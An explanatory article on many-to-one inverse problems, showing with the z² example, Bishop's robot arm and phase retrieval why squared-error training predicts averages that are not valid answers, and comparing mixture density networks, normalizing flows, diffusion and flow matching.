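# Why squared-error predictions for many-to-one inverse problems fall between the correct answers, and why point metrics do not show it

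## What is a many-to-one inverse problem?

An inverse problem is the task of working backwards from a measurement to what produced it. A CT scanner records how much of an X-ray beam passes through a body from many directions, and software reconstructs the tissue inside. Geophysicists measure gravity at the surface and infer the density of the rock underneath. Predicting the X-ray readings from the tissue is the forward problem. It follows the direction of cause and effect and normally has one answer, because the same body gives the same readings apart from some noise.

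The inverse problem often has several answers, because different states of the world can produce the same observation. The observation alone then cannot determine which state produced it. Such a problem is called *many-to-one*, after the mapping from states to observations. Bishop (1994) pointed out in *Mixture Density Networks* that this matters when predicting a single value, because the average of several correct answers need not be correct.

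Researchers now use neural networks for many of these problems. They simulate the forward problem thousands or millions of times, save each state with its observation, and train a network to predict the state from the observation.

### A square that has lost its sign

Suppose someone picks a number z at random between −5 and 5, with every value equally likely, and reveals only its square, x = z². The task is to recover z. Here z is the *hidden quantity* and x is the *observation*. Squaring is the *forward model*, the rule that turns a hidden quantity into an observation, possibly with some randomness. *Pointwise Metrics Mislead* (Baattrup, Jeppe and colleagues, 2026) uses this example, with a little noise on x, to test machine-learning models. *What's Wrong with End-to-End Learning for Phase Retrieval?* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) uses nearly the same example, with a range from −3 to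 3, to explain why neural networks struggle with phase retrieval, a problem in imaging.

Suppose x = z² = 9. Then z was either +3 or −3. Squaring removes the sign, so we can't recover it from x alone.

How likely each answer is depends on the *prior*, which is the distribution of z before x is observed. In this example the prior is flat from −5 to 5, so z has a 0.02/10 = 0.002 chance of lying between 2.99 and 3.01, and the same chance of lying between −3.01 and −2.99. Values in both intervals have squares between about 8.94 and 9.06, so half of the observations between 8.94 and 9.06 come from z near +3 and half from z near −3.

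The distribution of z given one observation is the *posterior*. For x = 9 it puts probability ½ on +3, ½ on −3 and nothing anywhere else. Each separate peak is a *mode*, and a posterior with more than one is *multimodal*. The general recipe for getting from prior to posterior is Bayes' theorem:

p(z | x) = p(x | z) · p(z) / p(x)

Here p(z) is the prior, and p(x | z), the *likelihood*, is the probability of observing x if the hidden quantity were z. p(x) is how common the observation is overall, and it only rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to one. The textbook *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (Bach, Baptista and colleagues, 2024) defines the solution of the inverse problem as the whole posterior. By that definition, a single number, such as the highest peak or the average, summarizes the solution and in general leaves something out.

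The probability of each answer depends on the prior. If positive numbers were twice as common as negative ones, an observation of 9 would mean +3 with probability ⅔. If z were never negative, it would mean +3 for certain. *Sampling Distributions as Regularization in Learned Inverse Problems* (Babyale and Mead, 2026) shows that a neural network's prior is the distribution its training examples came from. So a network trained only on positive z would output +3 for every 9, and it would be wrong half the time if it were then used where negative numbers were as common as positive ones.

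In any particular case, only one of +3 and −3 was actually picked, but both are *possible* answers because each squares to 9. A many-to-one problem has several correct answers in this sense. Zero is not a possible answer to 9 because its square is 0.

### Lost information and measurement noise

An observation can be ambiguous because the forward model destroys information, as squaring destroys the sign, or because the instrument is imprecise. These two causes produce posteriors with very different shapes, although people often call both "uncertainty".

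When noise is the only complication, the posterior can have a single peak. If an instrument measures z directly, with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) error of standard deviation 0.5, and reads 3, the posterior is a single bell curve centred on 3. The true value might be 2.6 or 3.3, but 3 is both the average and the most likely value. The lecture notes *Data Assimilation and Inverse Problems* (2018) cover a similar case with a flat prior between −1 and 1. The posterior again has one peak, which is at the reading whenever the reading falls inside that range. More generally, Bach and colleagues show that when the forward model is linear and both the prior and the noise are Gaussian, the posterior is also Gaussian, so a centre and a width describe it completely. Many ordinary measurements are close enough to this case that one number with an error bar is a good answer.

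If the same noise is added to the square, so that x = z² + noise, a reading of 9 gives a posterior with two narrow bell-shaped peaks, one at +3 and one at −3. Each has a standard deviation of about 0.08, because z² changes about six times as fast as z near z = 3, and the noise's standard deviation of 0.5 divided by 6 is roughly 0.08. The probability density at z = 0 is lower than at the peaks by a factor of about 10⁷⁰. An instrument ten times as precise would make each peak ten times narrower, but there would still be two peaks in the same places.

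Noise blurs the two peaks together when x is small. At x = 1 the density at zero is about 14% of its height at the peaks, and at x = 0 there is only one peak. So the same forward model gives an easy problem for some observations and a badly ambiguous one for others.

Zeng, Deng and Herrmann prove a general version of this in *Twist Flow for Inverse Problems* (2026). Suppose two separated groups of states give exactly the same observation, and every state away from both groups gives an observation that differs from it by at least some fixed amount. Then, once Gaussian noise is small enough, the posterior splits into separate branches. In the running example, the groups are the single points +3 and −3. Every number between −2.9 and 2.9 has a square of at most 8.41, at least 0.59 short of 9, so a precise enough measurement rules them all out.

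A better instrument therefore reduces noise but cannot recover a lost sign. More training data cannot recover it either. Guilhoto, Kaushal and Perdikaris (2026), in *Multimodal Scientific Learning Beyond Diffusions and Flows*, distinguish "genuine physical ambiguity" from measurement noise and note that a posterior can keep its several peaks even with unlimited data and a perfect model. Babyale and Mead similarly note that the posterior's spread disappears if the forward model is one-to-one and noise-free over the range of the prior, and otherwise persists however accurate the network is.

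Lost information always leaves several correct answers. Noise generally doesn't produce separate peaks, though it can in unusual cases, such as when an instrument always reads exactly one unit too high or one unit too low. The correct answers left by lost information need not be isolated points. In another example from *Data Assimilation and Inverse Problems*, the hidden quantity has two components and the observation is the sum of their squares. An observation of 9 makes every point on a circle of radius 3 a correct answer. If all these points are equally likely, their average is the centre of the circle, which is 3 units from each of them.

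### Where such problems turn up

Bishop used a robot arm with two links. The angles of the joints fix where the hand ends up, but the hand can reach many points in two ways, with the elbow up or with the elbow down. (Other points, with the limits he set on the joints, are within reach in only one of the two positions.)

Zhang and colleagues work on phase retrieval, the recovery of an image from the intensity of the light it scatters. Detectors cannot record the phase of a light wave, which is how far along the wave is in its cycle. An image, a shifted copy and a suitably flipped copy can therefore all give the same measurement.

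In particle physics, the missing information can be an entire particle. Baattrup and colleagues study simulated collisions in which two neutrinos escape undetected. The neutrinos' momenta have six unknown components, and only two direct measurements constrain them. The detector also adds ordinary noise to the measured energies of the particles it does register.

### Scoring a single prediction

Many models return one value of z for each observation. This is a *point prediction*. Since the data usually come from a simulator, researchers know the true z and can measure how far off each prediction was. The error is the prediction minus the truth, and the *squared error* is that number times itself. Here are three cases with made-up predictions:

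| Case | True z | Prediction | Error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

The *mean absolute error* (MAE) is the average size of the errors, which here is (1 + 0 + 2)/3 = 1. The *root-mean-square error* (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error, which here is √(5/3), or about 1.29. RMSE gives large errors more weight than MAE does. A model that was off by exactly 1 in all three cases would also have an MAE of 1, but its RMSE would be only 1.

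Scores like these, which compare one predicted value per case with the true value, are *point metrics*. Baattrup and colleagues find that RMSE and MAE are the main measures in particle reconstruction, CT, image sharpening, climate modelling and geophysics. Researchers in these fields also routinely train their models to minimise the same quantities.

### The distribution over a whole dataset

Scientists often care little about any individual z. A particle physicist who reconstructs a million collisions may want only the histogram of some quantity over all of them, because a bump or a long tail can point to a new particle or determine the value of a physical constant. The distribution of z across all observations in a dataset is the *marginal distribution*.

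In the running example, the marginal distribution is flat. If 10,000 cases are sorted into 50 equal bins between −5 and 5, each bin holds about 200. But the posterior for each observation x is a pair of spikes at +√x and −√x, so for x = 9 the spikes are at 3 and −3. Averaging these posteriors over the dataset gives the flat marginal distribution.

Particle physicists call the histogram of a marginal distribution a *spectrum*. Meteorologists use the word for the *power spectrum*, which describes how the variation in a field, such as a temperature map, divides among wavelengths, from weather patterns thousands of kilometres across down to small local features. Randomly shuffling the grid points of a temperature map leaves the histogram of temperatures unchanged but alters the power spectrum, because it breaks up the large patterns.

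RMSE and MAE measure only how far each prediction is from the true value, and take no account of these distributions. A model that answers 0 whenever x = 9 is always off by 3, which may or may not look bad next to other models' errors, and neither score shows that 0 was never a possible answer. Models trained on squared error tend towards such in-between values. *Resolving Multi-Modal Regression by Difference-Quotient-Based Clustering* (2026) says of the resulting average that "it predicts a value that never occurs", and Guilhoto and colleagues warn that it may correspond to no physical state. Yet in tests by Baattrup and colleagues, models of this kind had the lowest RMSE. A low RMSE therefore doesn't show that a model's predictions are possible answers, and researchers need another measure to check that.

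## Why does squared-error training settle between the correct answers?

Suppose again that x = 9, so that z is equally likely to be +3 or −3. A model that answers 3 is right half the time and off by 6 the other half, so its squared error averages (0 + 36)/2 = 18. A model that answers 0 is always off by 3, so its squared error is always 9. Squaring makes an error of 6 count four times as much as an error of 3, so an answer in the middle has a lower average squared error than either correct answer.

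### The average has the lowest squared error

The same holds for any posterior. The *conditional mean*, m(x), is the average of z over the posterior for x. For x = 9 it is 0.

Suppose a model answers f for some observation x. Adding and subtracting m(x), written m for short, splits its error into two parts:

f − z = (f − m) + (m − z)

Squaring both sides gives

(f − z)² = (f − m)² + 2(f − m)(m − z) + (m − z)²

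Now average over the posterior. Only z varies, because f and m are fixed once x is known. The average of m − z is zero, since m is the average of z, so the middle term disappears:

average of (f − z)² = (f − m)² + average of (m − z)²

The last term is the posterior variance, which does not depend on f. The first term is zero when f = m and positive otherwise, so the expected squared error is lowest at f = m. For x = 9, m is 0 and the variance is 9, so the formula becomes f² + 9. This gives 18 for an answer of 3 and 9 for an answer of 0, as before.

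A model whose output can be set separately for every x therefore minimizes expected squared error by predicting m(x) for each x. Bishop derives the result for neural networks this way. If z has several components, the calculation applies to each. The result holds for a posterior of any shape, as long as its variance is finite.

In the running example, +√x and −√x are equally likely for every x, so m(x) is always 0. The best squared-error model therefore outputs 0 for every x, even though x determines z up to its sign. Baattrup and colleagues trained a small network on the noisy version of this problem, and in all five training runs it converged to a constant output close to 0.

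### More data and larger networks

The proof averages over all possible cases and assumes that the network can represent m(x) and that training finds it. In practice, a network trains on a finite number of cases and neither assumption holds exactly, which raises the question of whether a real network could avoid settling between the correct answers.

Finite data can hide the ambiguity. Without noise, two training examples almost never have exactly the same x. One might pair 8.99 with +2.998 and the next 9.02 with −3.003, and a flexible enough network could fit both by jumping from one sign to the other. Tayal, Lai and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Problems, Deep Learning, and Symmetry Breaking*, describe the resulting target as a wildly oscillating function, which gets harder to fit as the examples become denser. Following every jump would not improve predictions on new cases, because the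 sign of the nearest training example does not predict the sign of a new z.

The average z near a given x tends to get closer to zero as the number of examples grows. Out of 1,000 examples, about four have x between 8.94 and 9.06, and there is a one-in-eight chance that all four z values have the same sign, which puts their average far from zero. Out of a million, about 4,000 fall in that range, and their average z is typically within 0.05 of zero.

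Zhang and colleagues saw this in phase retrieval. They trained a UNet, a common type of network for images, and measured its squared error on its own training examples. The error was 0.040 with 500 examples, 0.132 with 1,000 and 0.139 with 5,000, probably because the network had partly memorised the smallest set and could not do the same with the larger ones. A second network had an error of 0.136 even with 500 examples. After training on 5,000 examples, both networks typically returned objects with almost no magnitude.

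To check that the ambiguity was responsible, Zhang and colleagues chose one standard version from each set of images that give the same measurement, and converted every training image to its standard version. The UNet's training error then fell as the training set grew, from 0.008 with 500 examples to 0.0015 with 5,000.

The design of a network can also keep it from reaching m(x) exactly. In *An analytic theory of convolutional neural network inverse problems solvers*, Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2026) studied networks that remove noise or blur from images or fill in missing parts. Each output pixel depended only on a small patch of the input, while the true m(x) depends on the whole image. They derived a formula for the best squared-error answer under this restriction and compared it with the outputs of three kinds of trained network. The typical difference was at most about 6% of the full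 brightness range, and the formula held for training sets of 1,000 to 50,000 images. The match was weaker for images unlike the training data when there was little noise. The formula is a weighted average of pixels from the training images, so the restriction moved the networks to a different average rather than to one of the correct answers.

A larger network can't solve the problem either. Saad Saoud (2026) proves in *Settling* that if the average of the correct answers is not correct, adding capacity won't help a model trained to give a single answer with squared error. The paper's example is a route around an obstacle. Passing on either side works, but the average of the two routes goes through the obstacle. The averaged route hit something in all 100 test layouts.

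### How improbable is the average?

The average is a poor answer only if the peaks of the posterior are far apart compared with their width. Suppose the posterior consists of two equal bell curves centred on +a and −a, each with standard deviation σ. The mean is 0. At a distance a from its centre, a bell curve has exp(−a²/2σ²) times its peak height. Both curves contribute that much at 0, whereas at +a almost all of the density comes from one curve. So

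density at 0 ÷ density at a peak ≈ 2 · exp(−a²/2σ²)

| Distance a from the mean to each peak | Density at the mean, relative to a peak |
|---|---|
| 2σ | 0.27 |
| 3σ | 0.02 |
| 4σ | 0.0007 |

When a is σ or less, the two curves merge into a single peak at 0, so the mean is the most probable value. The true value is within one σ of the mean only about 2% of the time when a is 3σ.

The formula is for bell curves, and real peaks can have more density between them. In the noisy version of the running example, the peaks at x = 1 are about four standard deviations from zero, so the formula would put the density there at 0.07% of the peak height. The actual figure is the 14% given earlier, because the peaks are skewed towards each other. The formula therefore shows roughly how quickly the density between peaks falls, but the exact numbers depend on the shape of the peaks.

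If the two answers are not equally likely, the mean moves towards the likelier one but doesn't reach it. With probability w on +a and 1 − w on −a, the mean is

w · a − (1 − w) · a = (2w − 1) · a

In the earlier case where positive numbers are twice as common as negative ones, w is ⅔ for x = 9, so the mean is 1, whose square is 1. With w = 0.9, the mean is 2.4, whose square is 5.76. The mean comes within 0.1 of the correct answer 3 only when w is above 0.98, and there is hardly any ambiguity at that point.

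The average of the correct answers is always correct when every value between any two of them is also correct. A set with this property is *convex*. An interval is convex, but a pair of points or the rim of a circle is not.

### What symmetry does to the average

For many problems it is possible to work out where the average must be without calculating the posterior. Let S be a linear operation on the hidden quantity, such as flipping its sign, rotating it or swapping two of its components. Suppose S leaves the posterior unchanged, so that Sz has the same distribution as z once x is known. Then

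m(x) = average of z = average of Sz = S(average of z) = S m(x)

The second step uses the symmetry of the posterior. The third uses the linearity of S, which means that applying S to each value and then averaging gives the same result as averaging first and then applying S. S therefore leaves m(x) unchanged.

Flipping the sign leaves only 0 unchanged, so m(x) must be 0 in the running example. This result depends on the prior as well as the forward model. When positive numbers are twice as common, flipping the sign of z still gives the same x but changes the posterior, which is how the mean could be 1.

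Phase retrieval has a continuous version of the same symmetry. Each pixel of the hidden image is a complex number, which one can picture as an arrow on a flat surface. Turning all the arrows by the same angle leaves the measured intensities unchanged. If every angle is equally likely, the possible arrows for each pixel point equally in all directions, so they average to zero. Training data in which every overall angle is about equally common should therefore produce nearly empty images, like those Zhang and colleagues obtained.

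Swapping has a different effect. Suppose two identical objects are on a line at positions 1 and 3, and the instrument can't tell which is which. The hidden state is either (1, 3) or (3, 1). A swap leaves a pair unchanged only if its two numbers are equal, as they are in the average, (2, 2). The model therefore puts both objects at 2, although neither is there.

Ghahramani (1994), in *Solving inverse problems using an EM approach to density estimation*, describes a case of this kind in which sensors respond to two objects in a room. He notes that a network trained by ordinary regression to locate one object would always predict a single object somewhere between the two. Tayal and colleagues list other problems with such symmetries, including the separation of mixed signals, such as several voices on a set of recordings. There, two sources can trade places, or one can change sign, without changing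 the recordings.

Feeding a bad average back into the forward model exposes the error for x = z², since 0² is not 9. This check fails when the forward model is linear, because the average then reproduces the observation exactly, as *MUNDO* (2026) points out for the task of recovering detailed time series from coarse ones. For example, if an instrument reports only the sum of the two positions, (2, 2) gives the same reading of 4 as (1, 3).

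### Bishop's curve and robot arm

Bishop's 1994 report contains the classic demonstration. He generated 1,000 points from the curve

x = t + 0.3 sin(2πt) + noise

with t running evenly from 0 to 1 and the noise anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1. (Here t is the hidden quantity, the role that z has elsewhere.) A network with five hidden units, trained on squared error, learned to predict x from t very well, and the details of the training made little difference. He then used the same 1,000 points to train a network to predict t from x. This one had 20 hidden units, and the result he printed was the best he obtained after careful tuning. It was still a very poor fit.

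The curve rises, falls and rises again, so a value of x in the middle of the range can come from three parts of it. At x = 0.35, for example, the noise allows t to be between 0.09 and 0.18 or between 0.56 and 0.75. The average is 0.49, which is in neither range. At x = 0.5, however, the noise is large enough to fill the gaps between the possible ranges, so t can be anywhere from about 0.15 to 0.85. The average of 0.5 is then a valid answer, though not an informative one.

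Bishop's other experiment simulated the two-link robot arm, with an upper link of length 0.8 and a forearm of length 0.2. The network received a hand position and had to predict the two joint angles.

Suppose the elbow is bent at a right angle, so the distance from shoulder to hand is √(0.8² + 0.2²), or about 0.825. To reach a target at that distance, the upper link can point 14° to the left of the target with the elbow bent to the right, or 14° to the right with the elbow bent to the left. Measured in the same direction, the elbow angles are 90° and 270°.

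Averaging the shoulder angles points the upper link straight at the target, and averaging the elbow angles gives 180°, a straight arm. The hand ends up in the right direction but at a distance of 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0, so it overshoots the target by 0.175, most of the length of the forearm.

The same thing happens for any target that the arm can reach in both ways, because the two solutions are mirror images and the straight arm is halfway between them. Bishop found that the trained network sent the hand to the outer edge of its reach for those targets, and that the errors were larger than for targets with only one solution. He tried networks with 5 to 30 hidden units, and they all performed about equally well.

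Over 1,000 test positions, the root-mean-square distance between the target and the hand was 0.0578 for the best squared-error network and 0.0053 for a mixture density network, which predicts several bell curves instead of one value. If Bishop had instead compared the predicted angles with the angles that generated each target, the straight arm would have had an advantage, because it minimises the squared error in the angles.

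Ghahramani had already presented similar experiments at a 1993 summer school. He credits Jordan and Rumelhart with pointing out in 1992 that this problem limits how accurate any direct squared-error method can be. The arm in his experiments had three joints and a full reach of 2.5. A squared-error network missed its targets by a root-mean-square distance of 1.211, almost half of that reach.

Ghahramani also ran a test that isolates the cause. He fitted a combination of 60 bell curves to the joint distribution of hand positions and joint angles. When he averaged over all the solutions this model allowed for each target, the error was 1.128, nearly as bad as the network's. When he instead picked the most probable bell curve for each target and averaged only within it, the error was 0.134. He used the same fitted model both times, so it must have contained good solutions that were lost in the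 full average.

### Would another loss avoid the problem?

Many alternatives to squared error also make the conditional mean the best prediction. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) identifies a family of scoring functions with this property, called Bregman functions. Bishop shows that cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, also leads to the conditional mean. This is an advantage for a classifier, because the average of yes-or-no labels is a probability and describes the posterior over those labels completely. If the task is only to say whether z is positive, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, the average for x = 9 is 0.5, which is the correct probability because both signs are equally likely. If the task is to predict z itself, the average of +3 and −3 is 0, which is not a solution.

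Absolute error leads to the median, the value with half of the probability on each side, as the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) notes. This does not help for x = 9, because every answer from −3 to 3 has the same average error. An answer of 3 is off by 0 or 6, an answer of 1 is off by 2 or 4, and an answer of 0 is always off by 3, so the average is 3 in each case. Absolute error therefore does not favor the correct answers over the impossible ones between them.

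When the two answers are equally likely, any value between them is a median. If +3 has a probability of 51%, the median is exactly +3, whereas the mean moves only from 0 to 0.06. If noise gives the peaks some width, the median is near the inner edge of the larger peak, about two standard deviations from its centre. So absolute error can produce a plausible answer where squared error doesn't, but a tiny difference in the training data may determine which one.

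The median has another weakness when the hidden quantity has several components, because absolute error normally treats each component separately. Suppose an object is equally likely to be in any of three cells, and the model has to output 1 for the occupied cell and 0 for the others. Each cell is empty two times out of three, so its median is 0. The model therefore minimizes absolute error by predicting that all three cells are empty, even though one is always occupied.

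The remaining option is an all-or-nothing loss, which is 0 if the prediction is within some small tolerance of the truth and 1 otherwise. The best prediction is then the one with the most probability within that tolerance. As the tolerance shrinks, this prediction normally approaches the mode of the posterior, its highest peak.

*Maximum a Posteriori Estimators as a Limit of Bayes Estimators* (2016) constructs an exception, a posterior with a single highest point that the best predictions under an all-or-nothing loss stay away from along a sequence of ever smaller tolerances. *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* (2021) proves that no loss function has the mode as its best prediction for every continuous distribution with a single peak, though such losses exist for the mean and the median. An all-or-nothing loss is also hard to train on, because a small change in a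 prediction usually leaves the loss unchanged, which gives the training algorithm no direction to move in.

When a single answer is necessary, Bishop suggests choosing the branch with the most total probability, because the branch with the highest peak isn't always the most probable. A narrow peak that holds 10% of the probability can be taller than a wide one that holds the other 90%. For x = 9 the two branches are equally probable, and a model that always answers +3 gives a possible answer every time but is off by 6 in half of the cases.

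## Which models can keep all the answers?

A model can represent both +3 and −3 if it outputs a distribution instead of a single value. Mixture density networks, normalizing flows and diffusion models all do this, but their mechanisms and weaknesses differ. Another approach keeps the single output but changes what the loss compares.

### Mixture density networks

A mixture density network (MDN) describes the posterior as a sum of bell curves. For each curve the network outputs a weight, a centre and a width. With two curves, the predicted density is

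p(z | x) = w₁ · N(z; μ₁, σ₁) + w₂ · N(z; μ₂, σ₂)

where N(z; μ, σ) is the height at z of a bell curve with centre μ and standard deviation σ. The weights add up to one, and all six numbers depend on x.

The loss for each training case is the *negative log-likelihood*, −ln p(z | x), where z is the true value. It is low when the network gives the true value a high density. For x = 9, with the measurement noise from before, each peak has a standard deviation of about 0.08. The best single bell curve is centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 3, and its average loss is 2.52. Two narrow curves at +3 and −3 have an average loss of −0.37, so they typically give the true value about 18 times as much density as the single bell curve does. A single narrow curve at +3 leaves out one answer, and its loss would be about 2,600 every time the true value was near −3.

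Bishop trained an MDN with three bell curves on the same 1,000 points on which his squared-error network had failed. At x = 0.2 and x = 0.8, where only one part of the curve is possible, one bell curve had nearly all the weight. At x = 0.5 all three had comparable weights, and the predicted density had three peaks, one for each branch. The three peaks are only an approximation, because the noise fills the gaps between the branches there. When Bishop took the centre of the heaviest bell curve as a single prediction, it jumped between branches as x changed but always stayed well inside one.

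MDNs can still collapse to a single peak on a symmetric problem. Baattrup and colleagues found that MDNs with ordinary random starting values often ended up with effectively one peak on the noisy version of x = z². This probably happens because, when both bell curves start near zero with similar widths, each accounts for about half of the positive examples and half of the negative ones. The pulls to the left and right then nearly cancel, so little drives the two centres apart. Starting one centre at +1 and the other at −1 prevented the collapse in all five training runs.

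The modeler also has to choose how many bell curves to use. The number may not matter much for simple posteriors. Guilhoto and colleagues tried 1 to 16 curves on a one-dimensional problem and found that the fit stopped improving at around five but did not get worse with more. Other shapes can need many more curves. If noise blurs the circle of radius 3 from the earlier example by 0.08, it would take around a hundred round bell curves to trace it closely.

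### Normalizing flows

A normalizing flow draws a random number u from a standard bell curve and passes it through an invertible function g, whose shape depends on x. The result, z = g(u), is a posterior draw, and a new u gives a new draw. Because g is invertible, the model can also work backwards from any z to the u that produces it. This gives the density of z through the *change-of-variables* formula:

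p(z | x) = p₀(u) / |g′(u)|

p₀ is the density of the noise and g′ is the slope of g. Where g is steep, it spreads the same probability over a longer interval, so the density is lower. For example, if g(u) = 3 + 0.1u, the slope is 0.1 and the density is ten times that of the noise. If z has several components, a determinant of partial derivatives replaces the slope. Because the formula gives the density exactly, researchers can train a flow on the same negative log-likelihood as an MDN, without choosing a number of peaks.

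The weakness is in the gap between peaks. For x = 9, g must send nearly all negative values of u close to −3 and nearly all positive values close to +3, and it must climb from one to the other near u = 0. Rearranging the formula gives the slope it needs:

|g′(u)| = p₀(u) / p(z | x)

At z = 0 the posterior density is so low that this slope is about 10⁷⁰, far beyond what a network could learn. A less steep function takes longer to cross the gap, and every value of u along the way produces a false answer. If the slope is at most L, crossing from −2.9 to 2.9 takes up an interval of u at least 5.8/L wide. With equally likely peaks, that interval is around u = 0, where the noise is most dense:

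| Steepest slope of g | Minimum share of draws between −2.9 and 2.9 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 23% |
| 100 | 2.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.23% |

These false answers form a thin *bridge* between the peaks. Hagemann and Neumayer (2021), in *Stabilizing Invertible Neural Networks Using Mixture Models*, prove that the trade-off holds in any number of dimensions. The steepness of an invertible map from a single bell curve must grow without limit as the map fits two separated peaks more closely and leaves less probability between them.

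Their remedy is to start from noise with several peaks. If the noise and the posterior both have peaks at +1 and −1, g can leave the noise almost unchanged, so its slope can stay near 1. A second network sets the weight of each noise peak from the observation. In their experiments this gave much better samples on problems with several answers, but it again requires choosing a maximum number of peaks.

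Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, prove a related limit on how many separate answers a smooth map can give a meaningful share of the probability. They also measured the trade-off in models that plan routes around obstacles. These models use flow matching, a method described below that also turns noise into answers through a smooth map. On the tasks with two and four possible routes, the maps were steep and almost every route they produced was valid. On two tasks with 16 possible routes, the maps were much less steep. About half of the noise values between those for different routes produced invalid routes, and the success rates were 47% and 41%. These tasks were harder and also had more routes, so steepness may not fully explain the results. A squared-error model failed every time on all four tasks.

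### Why don't diffusion models collapse?

Diffusion models also turn noise into posterior draws, but in many small steps. Researchers add random noise to the true z and train a network to estimate the original from the noisy value, the noise level and x. The draws do not collapse to the average of the correct answers, even though the loss is squared error and the best possible network therefore returns a conditional mean.

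They don't, because the noisy value contains information about which answer is correct. Suppose x = 1 with no measurement noise, so z is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The network receives v = z + noise, where the added noise has standard deviation s. By Bayes' theorem, the probabilities of +1 and −1 are proportional to exp(−(v − 1)²/2s²) and exp(−(v + 1)²/2s²). After multiplying out the squares and cancelling the common factors, these become exp(v/s²) and exp(−v/s²). The mean is therefore

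(exp(v/s²) − exp(−v/s²)) / (exp(v/s²) + exp(−v/s²)) = tanh(v/s²)

The function tanh is S-shaped, rising from −1 to +1 through 0. If v = 0.5 and s = 5, the best estimate is 0.02, because a value this noisy gives almost no information about the sign. If s is 0.5 instead, the estimate is 0.96, which is still an average, but one of the two answers now has almost all the probability.

To generate an answer, the model starts from pure noise and removes it gradually. At each step the network estimates z, and the difference between v and this estimate is the estimated noise. Halving the noise means moving v halfway towards the estimate. Here is what happens from a starting value of 2:

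| Noise level s | Current value v | Estimate tanh(v/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.00 | 0.08 |
| 2.5 | 1.04 | 0.16 |
| 1.25 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| 0.625 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| 0.3125 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

The last step moves all the way to the estimate, so the answer is +1. A starting value of −2 would likewise lead to −1. Positive and negative starting values are equally common, so the two answers are too. If the model had moved all the way to its first estimate, it would have returned 0.08, which is close to the mean of 0. This one-step answer gets closer to the mean as the starting noise increases.

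Flow matching works on the same principle. The network sees a mixture, t · z + (1 − t) · u, of the true value z and random noise u, and learns to predict z − u, the direction from the noise to the true value, again with squared error. At t = 0 the mixture is pure noise and contains no information about z, so the best prediction is m(x) − u. Adding this prediction to u in one full step gives m(x), the conditional mean. With smaller steps, the later mixtures contain more of one answer, and the predictions point towards it. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) also note in *Much Ado About Noising* that a model trained to go from noise to an answer in a single step has the conditional mean as its best prediction. They used nine steps for the flow-matching models in their experiments.

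Small steps don't remove the bridge entirely. In the example above, about 5% of starting values, those within 0.33 of zero, end up between −0.9 and 0.9. Halving the noise once more before the final step would reduce that share to about 0.2%.

Guilhoto and colleagues also raise the concern that diffusion and flow-matching models may learn the shape of each peak but get the relative weights wrong. In the tanh example, if +1 has a probability of 90%, the best estimate at very high noise is 0.8, so the network can learn the weights there. At low noise, the estimate is close to +1 or −1 whatever the weights are. Errors at high noise levels can therefore produce valid answers in the wrong proportions.

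### Mixtures and flow matching on small datasets

Guilhoto and colleagues compared MDNs with flow matching on several scientific problems. They didn't test diffusion models but treated flow matching as representative of them. One problem was to recover z from

x = z/2 + 0.7 sin(5z) + noise

with z between −1.5 and 1.5, where up to five values of z can give the same x. In the other main test, a hidden setting determined whether a simulated system settled down or ran away, and the models had to predict its path from the starting position alone. For each method and dataset size they trained 12 networks and measured the average negative log-likelihood on new cases, where lower is better:

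| Training examples | Sine curve: MDN | Sine curve: flow matching | Hidden setting: MDN | Hidden setting: flow matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.73 | 16.71 | 87.3 | 665.9 |
| 100 | 2.48 | 5.41 | 77.4 | 146.0 |
| 200 | 0.72 | 1.36 | 50.6 | 16.1 |
| 500 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 3.4 | −9.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.00 | −5.5 | −12.8 |
| 10,000 | −0.04 | −0.05 | −13.9 | −14.0 |

The authors emphasise that MDNs do better when data are scarce, and the table supports this for 50 and 100 examples. But flow matching was ahead from 200 examples on one problem and from 500 on the other, and by 10,000 the two methods were nearly equal.

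Some of the gap at the top of the table may be due to overfitting, because the networks trained for tens of thousands of steps even on 50 examples. With a smaller network on the sine curve, the gap at 50 examples shrank from about 14 to 1.5, and at 100 examples the methods were level. From 1,000 examples onwards, the MDN was slightly ahead, the reverse of the result with the larger network. In a third problem, where a particle falls towards one of three attracting bodies, the MDN was ahead in all three versions tested.

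The likelihood scores also do not show how the models differ in the gaps between answers. On the sine curve, flow matching put too much probability in these gaps even with 10,000 examples, as the steepness limit would suggest. Flow matching is also slower than an MDN, which describes the whole posterior in one pass through the network. A diffusion or flow-matching prediction typically takes 20 to 100 passes, according to Guilhoto and colleagues.

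### Training through the forward model

If one valid answer is enough, there is a simpler way to avoid the average. The usual loss compares the network's output ẑ with the true z. Instead, one can put ẑ through the forward model and compare the result with the observation. For x = z², this replaces (ẑ − z)² with

(ẑ² − x)²

For x = 9, the new loss is 0 at both +3 and −3 but 81 at their average, 0, so the average no longer gives the lowest loss. Training pushes a positive output towards +3 and a negative one towards −3, so the network's starting values determine which answer it learns.

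Jordan and Rumelhart proposed this approach in 1992 and called it learning with a "distal teacher", because the error is measured on the distant outcome of an action, not on the action itself. Training requires calculating how a small change in ẑ would change the outcome. When no formula for the forward model is available, a second network can first be trained to approximate it.

The method gives no distribution and ignores the prior. Even if positive numbers were twice as common as negative ones, the loss would be 0 for both +3 and −3, and the network might always answer −3. The method also can't rule out an average that reproduces the observation, such as (2, 2) in the earlier example where the instrument reports only the sum of two positions.

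### Do robots need more than one answer?

Robotics is a practical test of how much these differences matter. Researchers often train a robot's control network, or *policy*, to imitate human demonstrations. The policy predicts the robot's next movements from camera images or other sensor readings. People may do the same task in different ways, so one observation can have several correct actions, and a policy trained with squared error might average them.

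*Diffusion Policy* (2023) applied diffusion models to this problem and found that its policy could learn two ways of doing a task and use only one in each attempt. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) reports that the method improved results by an average of 46.9% across 12 tasks, and that its developers credited this partly to the method's ability to represent several actions.

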